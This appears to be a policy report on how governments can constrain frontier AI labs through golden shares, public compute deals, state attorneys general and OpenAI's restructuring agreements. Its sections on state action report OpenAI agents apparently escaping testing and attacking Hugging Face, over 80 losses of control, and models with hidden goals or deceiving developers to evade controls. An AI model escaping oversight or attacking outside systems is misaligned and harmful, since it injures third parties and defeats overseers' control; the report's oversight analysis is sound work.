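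Directors would need a resolution to abolish a lab's safety committee, and the government could refuse consent. But the directors could keep the committee and stop sending it test results, or appoint the chief executive's friends to it. Oversight can also change through reporting lines. Observer's *Nvidia’s Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board said its new compliance chief would answer to the board, then within a week placed that officer under the chief executive. A useful veto would therefore cover changes to the committee's members, its access to information and the people it reports to.

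**Training.** Directors may approve a budget for chips and never hear about a particular training run. Staff also don't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. If the list required consent for any model that could break into well-defended networks without help, the lab would already have such a model by the time tests showed that it needed consent.

The charter can also cover decisions made below the board. U.S. Steel's salespeople set prices every day without asking shareholders, but the 85 percent rule still binds them, and officials can check compliance against a published index. The nearest equivalent for a lab is the amount of computing a training run will use, which staff can estimate beforehand. The list could require consent for any run above a set amount, and again if the model passed a capability test partway through. The computing threshold would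 catch some harmless models and miss dangerous ones that needed less computing. The usefulness of the capability test would depend on how often and how honestly the lab tested.

**Release.** Labs usually plan a launch weeks ahead, so an official would have time to block it if the charter required notice. Labs may resist this veto more than any other. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the evaluator OpenAI proposed in its June 2026 blueprint for federal law could not block deployment. OpenAI later asked Congress for evaluation gates. Even a veto over release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing its agents. The list would also need to include internal use.

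A golden share in one lab could not end racing between labs, because its competitors could still train whatever they liked. If Congress required the same share in every frontier lab, the result would be close to a licensing law, except that an unapproved merger or charter change would be void under corporate law. Parts of the administration would probably oppose even a single share. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said "We don't want government to get in the middle" when asked in September about government stakes in AI companies, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

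### Finding out in time

The government learned of U.S. Steel's plan to wind down its Granite City plant almost by luck. Lutnick "got wind of the plan" after the company had told its workers, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Invokes ‘Golden Share’ to Block U.S. Steel* (2025). Trump did not appoint Shapiro to the board until two months later. The government still had time to act because a steel plant takes weeks to wind down and hundreds of people knew about the plan. A lab could start a training run with a small team and tell nobody outside.

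A director chosen by the government would see the board's papers, but those may not mention the run. Observer points out that the government's Intel stake came without any right to information. It argues that no office in Washington could watch every company the government invests in, so oversight has to happen inside each one. For a lab, that could mean having to send the veto holder written notice and test results before each listed step. Evaluators working inside the lab could then check that the notice was accurate. Without them, a lab that underestimated or deliberately understated a model's abilities would never ask for consent, and the veto holder would have no reason to act.

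## What influence does public compute buy?

A government can also gain influence over labs by supplying chips, land, electricity or building permits. In return, it can ask for safety measures, such as better protection for model weights or a chance to test new models. This requires no change to the lab's charter, but the lab can refuse terms it dislikes.

Some governments lend researchers and companies time on public computers. Some lease public land to companies for private data centers. Others run national programs in which agencies and companies pool their computers, data and models.

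### Land in return for testing

President Biden tried the most explicit version of the bargain six days before he left office. His order of January 14, 2025, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each where companies could build data centers capable of training frontier models. The companies would own what they built. They would also pay for everything, including the environmental reviews and a fair market rent. To get a lease, they had to accept conditions that included these:

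- They would follow government standards for protecting everything at the site, including model weights.
- They would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to help it evaluate the risks of any model that somebody developed, ran or stored there.
- They would report who had financed the project and keep out investors whom officials considered a security risk.
- They would join in regular assessments of what their models meant for national security, and sell the government access at market rates or better.

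Because the testing condition covered even models that a lab only ran at the site, the government could have learned about some models long before their release, but it would not have gained the power to stop one. A lab could also have kept its most sensitive model in a data center on private land, where none of these terms applied. Safety was only part of what Biden wanted, since the leases also committed companies to help apply AI to military and intelligence work.

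President Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025. His replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers companies more support with fewer conditions. It promises land, faster permits and financial support that could include loans, grants and tax incentives, and it has no conditions about securing or testing models. In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House criticized the old order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). Biden's order did require companies to match their data centers with new clean power, but Trump could have dropped that requirement and kept the testing.

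### Data centers on Energy Department land

The next day, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private data centers (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). One was Idaho National Laboratory, where the department had identified about 44,000 acres. Applicants would have to fund the Idaho projects entirely themselves, and build, run and eventually dismantle them (*Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, 2025). The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) told clients to expect to pay for the lease mainly in cash.

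The Department of Energy withholds some of its most useful resources from companies at its Idaho site. According to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, they get land and a promise of quick environmental review but may not use the department's power network or water rights, so they have to find their own electricity and water.

The Savannah River Site in South Carolina is further along. In July 2026, the NNSA (2026), the part of the Energy Department that maintains America's nuclear weapons, picked the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease there. The planned 1-gigawatt data center would use about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. Amentum would build roughly 2 gigawatts of generating capacity on the site, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power.

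NNSA announced no conditions on the models trained at Savannah River, but officials could still put some in the lease, and they have the most bargaining power before they sign it. Amentum builds and runs facilities and doesn't develop frontier models, so its promises would not bind a lab that rented the computers unless the lease required Amentum to pass the conditions on. Biden's order dealt with part of this problem by covering operators as well as owners.

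### The Genesis Mission

The largest American program that pools public and private compute is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), his order in the Federal Register, compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project but does not set up a state AGI project. The Energy Department runs a shared platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, AI models and the government's enormous collection of scientific data.

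The department decides who may use the platform and must vet users carefully. Outside partners must follow strict rules on cybersecurity, classified information and exports. These rules protect the government's machines and data but do not cover the models that partners develop for their own business. OpenAI could follow every rule for handling a federal dataset without having to tell the department anything about its next model.

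OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were among 24 organizations that had signed memorandums of understanding with the Department of Energy by December 2025, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). The announcement does not give the terms. Officials may have negotiated some access to unreleased models, but outsiders cannot assume they did.

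By July 2026, the Department of Energy had chosen the first 278 projects for its Genesis Mission, and federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, as Burt (2026) reported in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. The program's goals include detecting biological threats early and designing weapons faster. Research teams usually keep their inventions while the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Some of this work needs its own oversight, and LawAI sees the program as a good occasion to modernize the rules for research that could also be used to cause harm, because the program combines AI, large datasets and automated laboratories.

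Even the supercomputers are only partly public. In October 2025, the Energy Department formed a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD to put two machines, Lux and Discovery, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An official quoted in The Star's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025) said the department would host the machines, companies would provide them and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. Argonne National Laboratory describes its partnership with Nvidia and Oracle in similar terms. The department therefore has no spare chips to withhold from a lab that refuses its conditions.

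| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls the machines | Conditions on a lab's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases under Biden's order | The companies | The companies | Weight security and government evaluations |
| Leases under Trump's order | The companies, perhaps with federal aid | The companies | None in the order |
| AMD supercomputers at Oak Ridge | Companies supply machines and capital | The department hosts them, and both sides share the computing power | None announced |
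| Genesis platform | Federal agencies and companies | The Energy Department | None in the order |

### India, Europe and Britain

Public compute matters more to developers who can't raise billions of dollars. The IndiaAI Mission, a government program to build up Indian AI, subsidizes the chips that startups and researchers rent from private data centers. In April 2025 it chose the startup Sarvam AI to build a national language model. Kalash cites reports that the Indian government could take a small stake in Sarvam as a result of its support. He thinks the principle matters more than the size of the stake, because a state that supplied the compute would be claiming part of what the company made with it.

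India could have asked Sarvam for safety tests as well as shares, and Sarvam would have found it hard to refuse. But Sarvam is a struggling startup, not a frontier lab, so its agreement would be no evidence that Google would accept the same condition.

The European Union combines public and private money. Its "AI factories" are built around public supercomputers that startups and researchers can use. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for much larger "gigafactories," with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU could attach conditions to the use of that capacity, such as requiring developers to test models before using them internally, which the AI Act does not clearly require. But these conditions would apply only to developers that wanted European chips, and the leading American labs have many other places to train.

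In 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. Academics can use it to study AI safety without asking a lab for computing time. This makes the people who check the labs' claims less dependent on those companies, but it doesn't give Britain leverage over them.

### What the labs can't buy elsewhere

The American government's spending is tiny next to the industry's. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, they would spend as much as the $5 billion federal commitment to Genesis in two and a half days. The comparison is rough, since the companies build for all kinds of customers and the federal money pays for science, but a better one would still show a very large gap.

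Congress is also reluctant to spend more. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft would instead allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Darío Gil, who directs the program, said "we are limited by funding."

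Labs don't seem desperate for more compute. METR's November assessment of Anthropic tentatively found no strong sign of a coming shortage. A lab in this position might accept a few conditions in exchange for a convenient site, but it probably wouldn't give up control of its release decisions.

Electricity gives a government more leverage than money does, because a new data center can wait years for a grid connection. Kim suggests the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, as a precedent. During the First World War, the government began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River. In 1921 Henry Ford bid to buy the factories and lease the dam, promising a million jobs. Congress turned him down, and the authority later expanded public control over the region's power.

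A government that owns scarce electricity can choose its customers and set terms. In 2024, xAI needed approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, to draw 150 megawatts for its data center in Memphis. But xAI also ran its own gas turbines there, and the approval concerned the electricity supply, not the safety of its models. The government has even less leverage at the Energy Department's sites, where companies have to bring their own power.

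Permits are harder to get around, since no private seller can offer a substitute for a reactor license or an air-pollution permit. Yet Trump's order directs the Environmental Protection Agency to help speed up permits on both private and federal land, without requiring anything on AI safety in return. A later president could be less generous, but officials would probably still need a new law before they could deny a lab an air-pollution permit for refusing to let them test its models. They have more freedom with a lease, because the government acts as a landlord and can choose its tenants.

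### Trading help for a look at unreleased models

A government could also use public support to learn about the models that labs keep for internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that labs share this information in return for access to energy and help with security. Most of the paper's writers work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

They expect such a trade to become more important. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest workers, so a model that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on the market. The lab with the best model could then improve it faster than its competitors improve theirs, and would have a reason to show outsiders less. Stix and colleagues worry that a model with hidden goals could help build its successors without anyone noticing, or that a company could quietly gain enough power to threaten democratic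 institutions.

Under the proposal, a lab would write a report on a model's abilities, test results and safeguards before its staff started using the model, and share the report with selected government agencies. Officials would then learn about models that the review in the June 2026 order might never cover.

The trade works only if the government is willing to withhold what it offers from labs that don't share information. Washington now offers land and faster permits to companies that promise nothing about their models, so a lab has little reason to share information in exchange. Stix and colleagues also address their recommendations to companies and mention the trade only as an opportunity, so a lab could follow only the parts it liked. A lease that required embedded evaluators would give the government better evidence than a lab's report on itself.

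A more basic problem with giving labs electricity in exchange for access is that they can use it to train larger models, so the government would learn more about a danger it was helping to increase. Security help has less of this drawback. Government staff vetting and test attacks make the weights harder to steal without making the next model more capable, and labs can't easily buy the same help elsewhere. Officials who want to see unreleased models would therefore do better to offer security help than electricity.

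### When the government needs the labs

A government that builds its own programs on a few companies' products may hesitate to restrain those companies. Eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing to Genesis in October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together pledged slightly more than the Senate committee's draft would let the Energy Department spend on Genesis in a year. The pledges are in products and services, so they may cost the companies less than they are worth to the government. Agencies that can't get money from Congress still have good reason to want them.

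Suppose an agency runs its fusion research on an OpenAI model, and CAISI then finds that the model helps people make biological weapons. The agency's own scientists would be among the first to ask for an exception or a delay.

The government has shown no such reluctance so far. Anthropic had signed its Genesis memorandum by December 2025, and six months later the Commerce Department restricted two of its models. Anthropic still pledged its $150 million in October 2026. The restrictions are weak evidence, though, because the program was new in June and Commerce acted without asking other agencies. More than 15 agencies now take part in Genesis, so more of them would have something to lose from a similar order.

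Using several suppliers makes it easier to restrain any one of them. The Energy Department has agreements with competing labs and chipmakers, and it wants Genesis products to work on any company's hardware. If officials suspended one lab's model, researchers could switch to another. But this would not help officials end racing between labs, because all the labs would have to stop at once. The suppliers would then all object together, and every agency that relied on them might object too.

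Kalash would keep support for a company separate from its regulation. He wants firms that receive public help to get no protection from safety rules and no promise of a rescue if they fail. They would also have to keep important public services running and deposit their safety documents with a third party. An agency could protect itself further by keeping older models that it can run on its own share of the national laboratories' machines. Its work would then slow down during a halt on new models but not have to stop.

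## What can state attorneys general require of AI labs?

State attorneys general are the chief legal officers of the 50 states and don't answer to the president. Any of them can sue a lab that breaks their state's general laws, such as those against misleading the public. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can also hold OpenAI to the charitable purpose it was founded for. In 2025 they used that authority to get a written commitment that a safety committee could stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

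### How charity law binds OpenAI

OpenAI's founders created it in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Everything a charity owns is a charitable asset, which its directors must use for the charity's stated purpose and may not give to themselves or to investors. They can sell assets, but only at a fair price, and they must use the money for the same purpose.

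State law makes the attorney general responsible for enforcing a charity's duties, because a charity has no shareholders to sue directors they suspect of cheating them, and the people it is supposed to help are usually too numerous or too vaguely defined to go to court. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity."

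Delaware has authority over OpenAI because OpenAI is incorporated there. California's authority comes from the Supervision Act, a state law that makes its attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charities and protecting their assets. According to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between the California Attorney General's Office and OpenAI, the act also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

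OpenAI's business is now in a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC, a legal form with much weaker public supervision. Delaware law requires its directors to balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of others the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. But the directors don't owe this duty to the public, and only shareholders can sue to enforce it. Those shareholders must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Somebody harmed by a model could sue the company on other grounds, but not because its directors neglected the public benefit.

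California's Supervision Act also mentions "public benefit corporations," but it uses the term for a type of nonprofit, so having that label doesn't bring a for-profit company under the act.

### How two states changed OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan on October 9, 2024, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation that took about a year and a half, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

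In April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to go further. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* argues that he could make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets, which the coalition valued at more than $300 billion, to other nonprofits. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told him the petition contained "serious misconceptions."

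Attorneys General Jennings and Bonta negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring. Neither could forbid it, but either could have asked a court to block it, and OpenAI had good reason to avoid a long lawsuit while it was trying to raise billions of dollars. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. The two attorneys general continued to press the board about safety. In a letter quoted by MLex, they wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this.

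In late October 2025, both agreed not to object to the revised plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). In return, OpenAI accepted terms that include the following:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
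- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore the shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive.
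- California must get at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, a cut in its power to appoint directors, or a headquarters outside the state.
- Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit committee twice a year.

California's agreement lasts until both sides consent in writing to end it, and the San Francisco Superior Court decides any disputes. Delaware decided not to object on the condition that OpenAI make similar commitments, and OpenAI must give the state advance notice of significant changes to its governance. Jennings said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom," according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original plan.

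| Term | Who can use it directly | What a state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing directors | The nonprofit's board | Sue if the nonprofit's directors betray its mission |
| Mission-only rule on safety | The company's directors | Ask a court to enforce the rule |
| Halting a release | The safety committee | Sue if OpenAI weakens or ignores the committee's authority |
| 21 days' notice | California | Demand missing facts, hire experts at the nonprofit's cost, sue |
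| Regular meetings | California | Ask questions, and sue if OpenAI refuses to meet |

### Who can actually stop a release

OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security in developing and deploying models. That right could cover how OpenAI tests models internally, which most of the federal tools do not.

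But neither state can use this power itself. If the committee allowed a dangerous release, Bonta could object at the next meeting or try to convince a judge that the nonprofit's directors had violated their duties. He would probably struggle in court, because judges seldom overrule directors who looked into a matter before deciding.

The committee is also not very independent. Its members sit on the nonprofit's board, and most of that board's directors may also sit on the company's board. Only two directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board within a year. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory," since he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The Foundation's wealth also depends heavily on its shares in the company, so a long delay could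 cost it money it planned to spend on charity.

The mission-only rule should make it easier for directors to be careful. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, a director who delayed a profitable model would have to weigh the shareholders' losses and might have to defend the decision in court. On safety issues, OpenAI's directors can answer that the charter forbids them to consider those losses. But they have to decide what counts as a safety issue, and a director who wanted an early launch could call the date a business decision.

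The notice requirement gives California time to react, but no veto. If OpenAI planned to sell control of the company, Bonta would have 21 days to study the deal and go to court. OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public, and it could do so without giving this notice as long as it didn't change its mission, its headquarters or who chooses the directors.

The nonprofit could also give up its control. It can appoint directors only while it holds a special class of shares, and the agreement lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to surrender them. Surrendering them would presumably count as a change of control and require notice, but the agreement does not say so explicitly.

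### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, has already tried to enforce its charitable purpose without the attorneys general. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, alleging that they "stole a charity." He asked the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men from their jobs and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

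On May 18, 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jury found that he had known about the conduct he was suing over as early as 2021. Musk said he would appeal.

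The court never decided whether OpenAI had misused charitable assets. The result left the 2025 agreements in place. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes the judge as deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials. Such deference is reasonable if the officials bargained well, but very few other people can correct anything they missed.

Musk also owns a rival lab, so he would have benefited if OpenAI had been forced to reorganize. In April 2026, OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The following month, the group EyesOnOpenAI complained to Bonta's office about shares that several current and former OpenAI leaders held in Cerebras, a chipmaker that does business with OpenAI. ArcaMax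 reported that the group called these ties "evidence of self-dealing." The two offices have to work out which of these complaints concern the charity's mission and which are mainly attempts to gain an advantage in a separate dispute.

### What the states did after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, less than nine months after the agreements. Fifteen states, most of them Republican-led, wrote to OpenAI and told it to preserve its records, protect employees who reported problems, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, published by the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. The states can't force a company to stop testing by sending a letter, but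 they warned OpenAI that they might sue.

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under close watch, while deliberately leaving out safeguards during testing and ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Bonta also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework calls for.

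The inquiry did uncover new information, as OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But Bonta complains that the company otherwise answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. State lawyers can demand documents from a lab, but they may learn much less than an evaluator who works there.

OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found. The company told the Associated Press that it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

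Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, according to the complaint's title page, which cites no charity law. The choice makes sense because the 2025 agreement covers who controls OpenAI and who may halt a release, but contains no detailed rules for isolating or monitoring a model during tests. The Unfair Competition Law also provides for civil penalties, and Bonta can use it against companies that were never charities.

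The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counted once, each defendant would owe $200,000. If the court counted all of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took against Hugging Face, each would owe about $44 million. Neither sum would matter much to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Any penalty the Foundation paid would also come out of money meant for charity.

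A court order could matter much more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky, install monitoring systems, and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If he wins, a judge could control how OpenAI tests models that the public never sees. But the case may take years, and judges will have to decide technical questions about systems that will probably have changed a great deal by then.

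At least eight other states had sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users by November, alleging that the chatbot harms children and gives dangerous medical advice. Florida's case names Sam Altman personally, makes ten claims, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). These cases are not about catastrophic risks, but a settlement with many states could set rules for the whole country. In 1998, 46 states settled with the big tobacco companies, which agreed to limits on cigarette advertising that Congress had not imposed.

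### Fines under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have also given their attorneys general laws to enforce against frontier labs. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A developer can violate the law by ignoring its own safety framework, failing to report a critical incident, or misleading the public about catastrophic risks.

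Bonta's claim about the Preparedness Framework closely resembles one under SB 53. The title page of his complaint doesn't cite that law, though the Unfair Competition Law lets him build a case on violations of other laws. SB 53's reporting duty applies less clearly to the Hugging Face attack. As with stolen weights, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

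Once the RAISE Act takes effect in January, New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are tiny for a frontier lab, since a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The bigger risk is that a lawsuit would expose internal documents and damage the lab's reputation with customers and investors.

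The RAISE Act also creates an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee frontier developers. That office might develop technical knowledge that an attorney general's lawyers lack, particularly if the state pays enough to hire people who could otherwise work at a lab.

### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can preempt state AI laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. That December, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The president can't repeal a state law by himself, so the order's effect depends on whether judges accept the government's arguments.

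California has kept passing AI laws anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed two more AI safety bills and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta's office says in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that he opposed all three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. In September he also joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate the most powerful models, so he apparently thinks state regulation alone is not enough.

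Labs can challenge state laws in court. In December 2025, xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta to block a state law that requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

Charity law would be harder to override than SB 53. The 2025 proposal targeted rules written for AI and exempted laws that treat AI like everything else. Laws against diverting a charity's property or deceiving customers apply to hospitals, car dealers and AI labs alike. Congress could still exempt the labs, but members would have to justify letting only AI companies do these things. The October 2025 terms with OpenAI are therefore among the safest from a hostile administration.

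### Money, politics and technical skill

State officials have their own conflicts of interest. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn a large state budget deficit into a surplus. The 2025 agreement reflects this interest. It includes praise for the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings, and requires the same 21 days' notice for moving the headquarters out of state as for changing the mission. Bonta still sued a year later, but the state's financial interest could affect how much a future attorney general demands in a settlement.

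Some attorneys general may care more about what a chatbot says than about how safe it is. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after their chatbots ranked Trump poorly among recent presidents on antisemitism. He relied on consumer protection law, as Bonta did. A lab that faces 50 attorneys general with different politics might change a model's answers just to avoid lawsuits.

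Lack of expertise is a more constant problem. Attorneys general mostly employ lawyers, and their public statements sometimes get technical facts wrong. Pennsylvania's announcement, for example, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July 2026, when the company was testing it internally. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice. To find out whether a new model could escape its test environment, Bonta's office would have to pay for its own specialist. The state could fix this cheaply by funding a small technical team, or by requiring evaluators who work inside labs to share their evidence with the office.

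### Anthropic, Google and Meta

In September 2026, Bonta said his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. He could sue Anthropic under the same consumer protection and nuisance laws, or under SB 53. But he couldn't easily get terms like those OpenAI accepted, because Anthropic was never a charity.

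Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation too, so only its shareholders can sue if the directors neglect the public benefit. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares for their own profit and can elect a majority of the board. The trust somewhat resembles OpenAI's nonprofit, but an attorney general oversees the nonprofit. Anthropic's lawyers wrote in 2023 that the company and some groups of long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust's terms, but they did not give that role to a public official. Delaware might claim some authority if a court found that the trust was charitable, though this is uncertain.

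Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are ordinary companies. Their charters don't require directors to put safety ahead of profit, and neither company has a nonprofit parent that a state could supervise. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to dissolve a corporation that abuses its powers, but a judge would be very unlikely to dissolve Alphabet because DeepMind had tested a model carelessly.

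Attorneys general are left with the general laws, which work better against some labs than others. Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its public promises about testing. A lab that promised less would be harder to sue for deception, so companies could respond to lawsuits like his by saying less about safety. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on promises, but Bonta would have to show that a lab's conduct endangered the public.

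A state could write OpenAI's terms into law for every frontier lab. Delaware could require every frontier lab incorporated there to have a safety committee with power over releases, but a lab could reincorporate elsewhere, as SpaceX did when it moved to Texas in 2024. California is in a stronger position because it could impose the requirement on any lab that does business in the state, and few labs would give up its customers and engineers. Such a law would also cover OpenAI's competitors, so a lab whose safety committee halted a release would be competing with labs under the same oversight. But the law would be written specifically for AI, and Congress would override such laws if it passed a preemption bill.

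## Which proposals combine these tools into one design?

A law covering every frontier lab would not settle who owns the labs or what say other countries get. Two researchers have proposed designs that answer both questions. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies build AGI with money from investors worldwide. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) wants the United States, its allies and the leading companies to build it together. The United States has also tried combining public and private control in other fields. In the 1960s it created Comsat, a private satellite company with some directors chosen by the president, and it still pays contractors to run its national laboratories.

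| | Bostrom's design | Belfield's partnership | Comsat | National laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Shareholders around the world | Allied governments and companies | Telecom companies and the public | The government |
| Who decides | The company, within government rules | The US government, after consulting allies | The company's board, with 3 of 15 directors chosen by the president | The government sets the mission, and a contractor manages the work |
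| Who can stop the work | The company or the host government | Mainly the US government | The board, regulators or Congress | The contractor or the government |
| Who profits | Shareholders, and governments through taxes | The companies, while member states get access | Shareholders | The contractor, usually through a fee |
| How other countries take part | They buy shares | They share costs and can withdraw | They voted in a partner body, Intelsat | They cooperate on some research |

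### A company the world can invest in

The simplest version of Bostrom's design has one publicly listed American company. Anyone can buy its shares, including the governments and citizens of rival countries, perhaps with a cap of 20 percent for any one country. The US government writes the safety rules and can block a product, halt work on more advanced models, or insist on vetting technical staff. It also promises not to nationalize the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell. Other versions have several companies, and Bostrom takes no position on whether one or several is better.

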